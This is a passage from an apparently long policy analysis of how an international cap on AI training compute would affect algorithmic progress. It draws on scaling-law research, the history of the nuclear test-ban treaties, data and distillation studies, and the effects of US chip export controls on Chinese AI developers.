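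OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit runs to 10^24 FLOP. Extrapolating by the same factor from runs of that size would predict results at 10^28 FLOP, well beyond the largest runs of early 2026. But OpenAI was predicting how a method it had already chosen would perform at larger scale. Choosing between two methods is harder, because a small error in either one's predicted loss can reverse their ranking.

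A large run also needs suitable settings, such as the learning rate, but trying hundreds of them at full size would be too expensive. Developers instead find the best settings for several small models and extend the trend. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), this works if the large model's loss is predictable and a slightly wrong setting does not become more harmful as models grow. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports that it worked for a small increase in scale. The settings came from runs with models of up to 398 million parameters, and they gave a loss within 0.01 of the estimated best when the researchers doubled the model's size, the amount of text or the number of passes through the text.

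Many researchers distrust experiments on very small models because the results have often failed to hold at larger sizes. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) blame poor tuning for much of this. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. A rough one appeared with 64 combinations, and an accurate one with 256. Small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who compares two methods after a few small trials may therefore be measuring which method happened to get better settings.

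Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle: whether a transformer should normalise signals before or after each step. Developers now normalise before, although an influential 2019 study found that normalising after was better for translation with plenty of data. In the small models, normalising before worked better over the range of sizes tested. Beyond that range, it remains better if both designs are assumed to have the same E, but if each has its own E, normalising after appears to become better eventually.

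E is hard to estimate from small runs, yet it makes up most of a large model's loss. It is about half of the loss at 10^18 FLOP and 85% at 10^26 on the transformer curve in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a design on predicted loss alone. They also looked at how hard each design was to tune and whether tuning got easier with size, and the design that normalises first did better on both. But they already knew which answer the field had accepted, so this is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about an open question would be.

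### Results that did not carry over

Some methods that help small models do little for large ones. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) examines what happens when a network's random starting parameters are smaller than usual. The change lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. The researchers found that two parts of the network's design were suppressing the benefit, and they restored it by removing those obstacles. They needed the larger model to notice the problem. That model was only about the size of GPT-2, so a cap would have had to be very tight to prevent the experiment.

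Small runs can also understate the gain from an innovation that helps larger models more. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), telling a model where its training documents came from seemed to help models with over a billion parameters more than it helped a 600-million-parameter model, though the trend was noisy.

Small runs also misled Kaplan and colleagues, and the Chinchilla experiments later corrected their rule. Lourie and colleagues cite work that attributes the mistake to choices that distort the results of small models most, such as how long to spend raising the learning rate at the start of training.

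Even a correct prediction of loss may not show what a model will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that performance improves reliably with scale on as few as 39% of tasks. They avoid this problem by comparing models trained on the same data, because such models have similar abilities when their losses are equal. Researchers who want to improve the data can't use this method.

### The test-ban treaties

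Nuclear designers lost their large experiments in stages. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a complete ban on tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections a year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. The treaty they signed that year is still in force and bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The nuclear powers kept testing underground to develop new weapons, as Hall (2026) notes in *30 years later*. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests in total, most of them after 1963.

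A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not ratify it for years amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* Both governments nevertheless said they would respect the limit from 1976, and the treaty took legal effect in 1990.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it will take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country recently ratified it. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China are still among those refusing to ratify it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification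 in 2023.

Most of the restraint has therefore been voluntary. The United States has observed a moratorium since its last test in September 1992. France began a final series in 1995, China stopped in 1996, and India and Pakistan last tested in 1998. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, and no country has openly tested since.

### What replaced explosive tests

The United States replaced explosive tests with its Stockpile Stewardship Program. US weapons laboratories use supercomputer codes to calculate how a weapon's explosives compress its core and how the nuclear reactions then develop. Scientists calibrate the codes by adjusting uncertain values until the calculations match measurements from past tests.

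New experiments supply data on parts of the process. In a subcritical experiment, explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, so scientists can measure how the metal behaves. In laser fusion, lasers heat and compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen, briefly creating conditions like those inside an exploding weapon. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) lists all of these activities as allowed under the 1996 treaty.

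The laboratories had once relied on very small nuclear tests. During an earlier moratorium, from 1958 to 1961, they found that some weapons already in production might produce a nuclear explosion in an accident. They investigated with 46 tests, each with a nuclear yield equivalent to no more than a pound of high explosive. By 2009, the laboratories' directors told the National Research Council that they would rather spend the money on modelling and other experiments than on tests of that kind.

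According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), the 2012 report found that the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable without explosive tests for the foreseeable future, and was better able to do so than ever before. Spring (2012) objected in *New Study Fails to Resolve Differences over Risks to U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* that technical experts still disagreed about the issues.

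### What designers could do without full tests

The 1974 treaty limited the size of tests but not their number, and designers kept producing new weapons under it. American engineers began developing the B83 bomb in 1979. Its maximum yield was 1.2 megatons, eight times the limit, so they could not test it at full yield, but they had data from large explosions before 1976.

A complete halt to testing was more restrictive. The National Research Council concluded that the established nuclear powers could maintain their weapons and probably modify them within the range of designs they had already tested. It thought Russia could almost certainly build new low-yield battlefield weapons from past designs. But it judged that Russia and China would probably need several tests of more than a kiloton before deploying new kinds of strategic weapon outside their tested range.

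France prepared for the halt in testing. Its government doubted it could manufacture identical copies of existing warheads without testing them, so it chose a "robust" design that it had validated in its final series of tests.

Countries that have run few tests can do less. The table shows what the council thinks tests of different sizes would make possible. A boosted weapon uses a little fusion fuel to increase the yield of a fission bomb, while a thermonuclear weapon uses a fission explosion to set off a second stage.

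| Largest explosive test | Country with few past tests | Country with many past tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Simple, bulky fission bombs | The same, plus limited insight into boosted designs |
| Under 1 ton | Experience with weapons physics | Safety tests and checks on some unboosted designs |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Work on better implosion designs | Proof tests of compact weapons |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | First work on small boosted weapons | Small boosted weapons and some small thermonuclear ones |
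| Above 10 kilotons | Boosted and thermonuclear weapons, eventually | New types of boosted and thermonuclear weapon |

History supports the first row. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without having tested its design, and South Africa built six bombs of a similar type without a nuclear test. The council also notes that India, Pakistan and perhaps North Korea acquired militarily significant weapons after only a few tests. More advanced designs have been less certain to work. K. Santhanam, who had helped run India's 1998 tests, said in 2009 that its thermonuclear device had fallen well short of the planned yield. Other Indian officials denied this.

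### Testing in 2025 and 2026

The voluntary halt has come under strain. In autumn 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy is responsible for such tests, and that later statements by senior officials left unclear whether Trump meant explosions. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. Specialists consulted for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

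The United States has since worked on detecting secret tests. On 30 September 2026, its National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to allegations that China is secretly carrying out hard-to-detect tests. A few days later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the two countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites.

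### What carries over to a compute cap

Scher and colleagues mention the 1963 treaty in their notes on training limits, and Daley draws lessons from the 1963 talks for verifying limits on AI. Neither uses the comparison to ask how much research would survive a cap. The 1974 treaty is the closest parallel to a training-run cap because it limited the size of each test but not the number of tests. Weapons designers' success under that treaty suggests that much AI research would continue under such a cap.

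Past large experiments would help AI developers as they have helped weapon designers. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, leading companies would still have records of runs a hundred times larger. When they wanted to predict how a modified transformer would behave at 10^26 FLOP, they could check their scaling curves against those records. A cap would therefore be less of an obstacle to research for companies that have the data. The cap might also preserve their lead over newcomers, much as the halt in testing favours countries with long test records. France's final test series suggests a further risk that developers might hurry to complete their most informative large runs if governments announced a cap well in advance.

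Old data would help less with a design as different from the transformer as the transformer was from the LSTM. Nobody would have trained such a model at large scale, so its performance at that scale would be uncertain, like that of a new type of warhead. This uncertainty would slow preparations for the end of a cap, but it would matter less while the cap lasted, since developers could test the new design fully at the largest permitted size.

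Practical knowledge can also fade. The National Research Council recommended that the United States keep its Nevada site ready for a nuclear test and maintain a library of testing methods. Engineers who had not run a very large training job for ten years would probably need time to relearn how, which would delay any jump in capabilities after governments lifted a cap.

### Why a cap might slow research less than a test ban

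A small training run produces a working model, whereas a subcritical experiment produces only measurements. AI researchers can therefore test, improve and use complete models at the permitted size. This difference favours continued progress, but it also makes cheating more rewarding. Weapon designers usually need several tests to gain confidence in a new design, and the National Research Council calculates that a country with a 90% chance of hiding each test has only a 73% chance of hiding three. An AI developer would need to hide only one large run to get a finished model.

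Loss also tends to fall smoothly as training runs grow, whereas nuclear reactions have thresholds. A chain reaction either dies out or grows, and fusion fuel does little until it is hot enough. Experiments that stay below a threshold leave designers uncertain about what happens above it. Small training runs should therefore be better guides to large ones than small nuclear experiments are, although this advantage is weaker because performance on many tasks improves unpredictably with scale.

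AI results are also easy to copy. A country that learns how to build a better warhead keeps the design secret and still needs scarce plutonium or enriched uranium for each one. An AI developer can publish a method that others adopt within days at almost no cost. One successful small experiment can improve every model under the cap, which again makes the cap less effective.

Losing large experiments may have had less effect on nuclear weapons design than the record suggests, because governments had little use for some new designs. According to the council, American laboratories studied several advanced concepts that would have needed tests of many kilotons, but stopped mainly because the military had never established a need for them. AI companies have customers who want better models, so they have more reason to look for ways around a shortage of large experiments.

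Governments also demand unusual certainty from a nuclear weapon, because it has to work the first time they use it. An AI developer can test a model before releasing it and correct many faults afterwards. If a new method fails in a large run, the developer loses time and money but can go back to the old one. It could therefore reasonably act on predictions that a weapons laboratory would reject.

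### Where AI researchers would be worse off

Nuclear weapon designers replaced test explosions with computation, which a compute cap would restrict. A supercomputer can simulate parts of a nuclear explosion, but no known calculation reproduces a large training run in detail using much less compute. Under a cap, AI researchers would have to rely on smaller runs and the curves they fit to the results. This suggests that a cap could slow some AI research more than a test ban slowed weapons research.

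Those curves also have less theory behind them than weapons codes, which combine test data with physical laws that apply at every yield. Researchers have no comparable theory of how neural networks learn. Lourie and colleagues tried many models of how the effects of different settings change with a network's size, and none worked consistently. Without such a theory, researchers can't easily tell when a trend is about to stop holding, so ideas that depend on very large runs would remain risky.

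The amount of compute that reliable small experiments need matters most under a cap on total R&D compute. Lourie and colleagues' comparison of the two normalisation designs took 1,535 runs, which together used about as much compute as 4.6 runs of a billion-parameter model. If such a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the whole comparison took roughly 6 × 10^20 FLOP. A research budget of 10^21 FLOP would be enough for only one such comparison, while 10^24 would be enough for about 1,800. A cap on the size of each training run, at either level, would allow any number of them, since the largest of the 1,535 runs used only about 2 × 10^18 FLOP on the same assumption.

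## How much progress comes from better data

Most of the experiments discussed so far changed a model's design or settings and kept the training data the same. Better data may account for more of the measured progress than changes to either. If so, the transformer's scale-dependence is a poorer guide to what a cap would do, because developers can clean up a dataset without a large training run. But some other ways of improving data require a larger model that has already been trained.

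### Data against design

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. The two have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge thinks no one could have matched it with Llama 2's kind of data without vastly more compute. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much like the tests researchers use to compare models. Millidge likens Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth, so some of the gain may be narrower than the scores suggest.

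Millidge admitted to having no detailed evidence and proposed a direct test: train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a small version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the recipe for GPT-2 with the one for OLMo 2, an open model from 2025, raised efficiency by a factor of 3.7. Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one raised it by a factor of 12.

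The gains from data and from the recipe overlap a good deal. Making both changes improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Data's share therefore depends on which change is counted first. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 90% of the combined gain if it is counted first and about half if the recipe is counted first.

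A rate of 1.57 times a year is also well below the usual estimate of about 3. Patel and Han note that their runs were too small to show many scale-dependent gains, and that they did not test synthetic or expert-written data. Their choice of benchmarks also affects the results. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the 2019 dataset, probably because the tests mostly reward familiarity with ordinary English web pages.

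Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared datasets at larger scale in *DataComp-LM*, a contest in which everyone uses the same training recipe on different data. They filtered a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the result. It scored 64% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66%, but training it took 6.6 times as much compute. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of better data, because Meta trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is efficient for a model of that size.

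Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using models they trained themselves. A model trained on 140 billion tokens of their data scored slightly higher than an identical one trained on 280 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, another filtered dataset, so the better data at least doubled efficiency. Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the high scores, because the scores did not fall when Li and colleagues removed the overlaps they had found between their data and two of the tests.

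### Reasons for doubt

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* seems to imply a smaller contribution from better data. It leaves only a factor of 6.5 unexplained, so data could have contributed at most that much if the rest of its accounting is right. A forum comment, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, raises this problem using an earlier version of the figures and suggests an answer. The experiments measured how well models predict ordinary text, whereas better data probably helps more with useful tasks. For example, a model that has never seen spam should be worse at predicting it, but that doesn't matter for most useful tasks.

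Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds Millidge's argument plausible but is not convinced that the numbers support it, because studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. In one of these studies, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that progress was sixfold a year. Including the distilled models lowered the estimate slightly, to about fivefold.

This is evidence that distillation is not the main cause of progress at the frontier. It is much weaker evidence that better data in general is not the main cause, because the models that remained in the sample also benefited from better data filtering. The exclusion of distilled models is unreliable too, since companies often do not disclose how they made a model. Ho and colleagues think it possible that OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

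Distillation probably matters more to developers who are catching up. Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), the source of the median rate of 16 times a year, is about catch-up progress. Scher includes distilled models, reasoning that developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. The 60 in the title comes from a weighted average of the same results. Both figures may be too high, because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks.

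### What each way of improving data requires

| Method | Main uses of compute | Training-run cap | R&D compute cap | Hardware cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering text | Test runs on small models | Hardly binds | Limits the number of tests | Slows the tests |
| Synthetic data | Running a model to write text | Binds only if the writing counts as training | Binds if it counts inference for research | Generation competes with other work |
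| Distillation | Training the teacher, running it and training the student | Stops larger teachers but not the use of existing ones | Makes new teachers expensive | Slows the training of new teachers |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | A model's many attempts at each task | Binds if post-training counts | Binds | Slows the practice |

Filtering is the easiest of these to continue under a cap. Li and colleagues used training runs of different sizes to rank ten ways of preparing data. Results from runs of 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which take 26 hours on one H100, correlated at 0.84 with results from runs nearly 300 times larger. For runs of 9.4 × 10^20 FLOP, the correlation was 0.98. A research budget of 10^21 FLOP would allow 50 of the smallest runs but only one of the larger, more reliable ones.

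Filtering can take very little compute. The best filter Li and colleagues tried was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words, which did better than asking a language model whether each document was helpful. They also tried filtering with a language model of 154 million parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, running that model over the whole pool would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which a tight R&D compute cap would rule out.

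A cap on training runs might even make filtering more valuable. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection helps small models most, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from nearly everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run may have to repeat many times. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1.8 trillion tokens, less than half of the 3.8 trillion in Li and colleagues' filtered dataset, while a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion. But Patel and Han note that most of the datasets they compared are selections from the same collection of web pages, and the gains from selecting again are limited.

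Synthetic data offers a way past that limit. In Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* (2025), Somala, Ho and Krier report that using GPT-4o, a stronger model, to generate text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. The European Union's AI Act counts synthetic data generation as training compute, but the Biden administration's executive order, no longer in force, did not. Under a definition like the American one, a developer could use any amount of compute to generate better training text and still keep the training run below the cap.

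Reinforcement learning environments are practice settings with tasks and ways to check the results, such as a copy of a shopping website where a model learns to place orders. Building one has traditionally taken more labour than compute, and Millidge notes that companies pay experts large sums for this work. Developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 had AI systems generate whole environments, which shifts some of the cost from labour to inference.

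The practice uses training compute, but it can improve a model a lot. Somala, Ho and Krier compare GPT-4o with o1, which they believe OpenAI made by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, and they estimate that the extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Some of the gain comes from letting o1 think for longer when it answers. A training-run cap that counted only pre-training would not restrict this kind of progress. A cap that counted all training compute would still let developers improve the environments, and Ho raises the possibility that better environments alone could sustain very rapid progress.

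Human examples may run short before compute does. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of records of people doing every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow a rapid acceleration in AI but not stop it.

### Distillation from models that already exist

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns which token came next. In distillation, a student model can also learn the probability a teacher model gave every other token, which carries more information. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

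Taken at face value, that is an efficiency gain of about 33-fold. This overstates the true gain, because an ordinarily trained model could also have saved some compute by accepting a slightly lower score. It also leaves out the compute used to train and run the teacher. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, training both models took 103, plus the compute used to run BERT for the student. With ten such students, the average counting BERT's training would be 13 units per student, and with a hundred it would be 4.

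*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds the same pattern in controlled experiments. Ordinary training always produced a given student more efficiently when the teacher's training compute was counted, but distillation was often more efficient when it was left out. An R&D compute cap would count the training of any new teacher, so distillation would save compute only if enough students shared that teacher. The compute for training existing teachers has already been used. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) treat distillation as a loophole in limits on training compute.

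Training the student can take very little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into another model. For a student with 32 billion parameters, that would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require approval. But the student must already be a capable model, so someone must have spent the compute to pre-train it. The student's size also matters. On a mathematics contest where R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

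Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. Under a cap, this would be a one-time gain. If governments limited training runs to 10^24 FLOP when the best existing models had used 10^26, developers could use those models as teachers only until the permitted models caught up with them. The table is based on the assumptions that distillation gives an immediate fivefold gain and that other algorithmic progress continues at a steady rate.

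| Other algorithmic progress per year | Years to match the old models without distillation | Years with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (s = 0.5 and a normal rate of 3) | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The old teachers would therefore stay useful for between one and six years, and most of their effect would probably come early. Some evidence suggests that small models close the gap even sooner. According to Epoch AI, models that run on a single gaming graphics card match the benchmark scores of the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, although the lag in everyday use may be longer. Governments could shorten the time the old models are useful by restricting access to them, but developers would still have any outputs they had saved.

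Once permitted models had caught up with larger existing ones, distillation could do little to raise the best capability available, and Scher's catch-up rates would be a poor guide to further progress. The same applies to rates based on inference compute, such as Tadepalli's 2.5 times a year, if *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is right that small models now need less compute to run at a given quality mainly because their teacher models kept improving. If governments instead set the cap at the present frontier, existing models would have no lead over permitted ones to begin with.

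A teacher model no larger than its student can still help a little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) looked for ways to use extra compute when training text was limited to 200 million tokens. Distilling a 300-million-parameter model into a new model of the same design lowered the loss. Training several small models and combining them also lowered it, and worked better than training one larger model. A training-run cap could allow every one of these runs even if their total compute was far above the limit, while an R&D compute cap would count the total.

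## Whether scarce compute turns research toward efficiency

A developer limited by a cap cannot improve its models by buying more compute, so better algorithms and data become almost the only legal way to compete. Economists call it induced innovation when a scarce or expensive input leads firms to invent ways of using less of it, as when high fuel prices push engineers to work on fuel economy. If a cap had this effect, algorithmic progress might continue at its old rate or speed up, and the surviving share s would be close to or above 1.

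Without a cap, a developer that wants the effect of three times as much compute can buy the compute or look for a threefold efficiency gain. It will presumably spend money on both until an extra dollar brings the same improvement either way. A cap rules out buying the compute, so money and staff should move to efficiency research.

Failed runs also cost less when they are smaller. Epoch AI suggests that leading companies tend to stick to proven methods because a risky idea that fails in a huge run wastes so much, while companies with less compute take more risks. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $500 million, one of 10^24 FLOP costs about $5 million at the same price per operation, so a developer limited to the smaller size could afford many failures.

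### Incentives that already exist

Zach Stein-Perlman objects in *Cruxes for overhang* that developers already want efficiency, because a threefold gain is worth a great deal to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. The essay, published by AI Impacts, is about what would happen if governments restricted training compute and later stopped. Stein-Perlman uses "overhang" to mean the improvement that leading laboratories could make quickly if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

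Stein-Perlman considers three ways in which a cap might speed up work on algorithms, and doubts all of them. Staff who now work on larger training runs could move to algorithms, which Stein-Perlman calls "kind of plausible" while suspecting that research labour isn't so interchangeable. Money could move too, but a shortage of money probably isn't what holds algorithmic research back. Laboratories might also have been making less algorithmic progress than they easily could, but it is hard to see why they would. Stein-Perlman offers these views as guesses, without data.

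A defender of the redirection argument can accept that laboratories work hard on algorithms and still expect a cap to change which ones they find. Researchers preparing for a run with twice as much compute look for methods that will use it well. Researchers who expect no more compute for years might look for other methods, including ones that help at the permitted size but not in larger models. Very large efficiency gains should also take little compute to test, because the methods that produce them need little compute to run.

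But many academics and hobbyists already work with little compute, so they have had good reason to look for such methods, and they have found some good ones, including Muon. Epoch AI points out that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models still came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. This suggests that scarcity alone rarely produces the largest advances, though it doesn't prove that compute made the difference, because those companies also had more researchers and paid them better.

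The gain from moving researchers is also limited. If a laboratory already puts half of its research effort into efficiency, moving everyone else can only double that effort. The estimates from company budgets and informal polling imply that a tenfold cut in experiment compute would leave progress at 13% to 40% of its former rate. Doubling the effort would raise that to between 26% and 80% at best, and less if researchers duplicated one another's work. Moving researchers could make up the whole loss only if efficiency research takes no more than 13% to 40% of the laboratory's effort today.

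A cap on training runs that left experiment compute alone would not cause this loss. Redirected effort could then raise s above 1, unless the cap also made developers lose a lot of scale-dependent gains. Redirection therefore seems a more serious problem for a cap on single runs than for a tight cap on all R&D compute.

### What DeepSeek changed because of its chips

American export controls on China are the closest thing to a natural experiment. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that complied with the rules. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as products of that chip. The H800 does the arithmetic used in training about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half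 the speed.

Slow communication between chips was a particular handicap for DeepSeek, whose mixture-of-experts design spreads its experts over many chips and has to send each token to the right ones. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines, reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, and arranged the work so that chips sent data while they calculated. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips can process and transmit faster than the usual 16-bit ones.

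These changes saved time on the chips DeepSeek had, but they did not reduce the number of operations, so they would help mainly under a hardware cap.

DeepSeek-V3 also used far fewer operations than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, but DeepSeek's used 37 billion parameters for each token while Meta's used all 405 billion, which accounts for nearly all of the elevenfold difference in chip-hours that Sanderson and colleagues report. Meta had considered a mixture-of-experts design but chose a simpler one because it was more stable to train. This fits the idea that a company with plenty of compute will pass up some efficiency gains. But Google also had plenty of compute and was already using mixture-of-experts models, a design that DeepSeek improved but did not invent.

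Other Chinese companies adapted in similar ways. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), which focuses on Tencent, reports that better training software let Chinese laboratories train leading models on weaker chips that the controls did not cover. In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion parameters. A model with fewer parameters may not use less computation, though, because it can pass each token through the same layers several times.

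Chinese developers are also still building larger models, as Chang (2026) describes in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is to have about 3 trillion parameters.

### How far Chinese models trail

If scarcity had made Chinese developers much more efficient, their models should be closer to the frontier than their compute would suggest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the time from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

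Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days only because time had passed. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind even though Amazon faces no chip controls, so access to chips is not the only thing that determines the lag.

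Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's training compute, and effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year. By a rough calculation, the developer would be about 11 months behind if it used the same methods as the leader. A shorter lag means that its methods, including any distillation, use compute more efficiently than the leader's.

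| Lag behind the frontier | Basis | Efficiency advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days | Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 6.5 times |
| 4 months | Epoch AI, average for 2026 | 4.4 times |
| 8 months | Private benchmarks, shorter estimate | 1.9 times |
| 10 months | Private benchmarks, longer estimate | 1.3 times |

The tenfold gap is an assumption. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, but the gap in training compute between any two models may be much smaller. Even if the gap is tenfold, distillation could make up most or all of the difference, since Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute needed severalfold. An unusual burst of efficiency research may therefore have contributed to the short lags, but it isn't needed to explain them.

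### Supports that a worldwide cap would weaken

Chinese developers got compute from sources that a worldwide cap would reduce or remove, such as chips rented abroad. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report that Nvidia chips in other countries were crucial to developing Kimi K3. *Whack-a-Chip* found that major Chinese companies were still obtaining chips the controls were meant to deny them, and Epoch AI mentions smuggling as a continuing source.

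They also learned from American models. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. Better safeguards against distillation have since slowed Moonshot's work, and a person familiar with Z.ai partly blames the safeguards for the delay to GLM-5.5. If scarce compute had mainly made these companies inventive, losing access to other companies' models should have mattered less.

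Published research and imitation helped too. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used borrowed innovations, and several laboratories produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. Epoch AI suggests that just knowing a breakthrough is possible encourages others to try to reproduce it.

Above all, Chinese companies' compute kept growing. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall gap in compute between American and Chinese laboratories has not changed much. If so, Chinese compute grew almost as fast as American compute, which was growing severalfold a year. The export controls kept Chinese companies behind their rivals, whereas a binding cap would freeze their compute.

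A newer American rule may provide a better test. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced American chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 750 H100s can reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about fifteen days, so even this rule allows a training run of that size.

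People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's rate of improvement would fall by at least half. The company apparently doesn't expect research to make up the loss. But this forecast comes from unnamed sources, and it is about the time between releases rather than algorithmic progress. A company that lost half its chips would need twice as long for the same training run even if its research continued at full speed.

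Constantin writes that Moonshot has responded by trying to rent more capacity in Europe and starting to distill models from Google and Meta, and that it plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Under a worldwide cap, renting capacity elsewhere or turning to other chipmakers would not get it past the limit, and distillation would help only until permitted models caught up with existing ones. Efficiency research would then be more attractive than it is to Moonshot now. The cap would also constrain the best-staffed laboratories, so many more researchers might work on efficiency than have done so in China.

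### How pollution rules redirected invention

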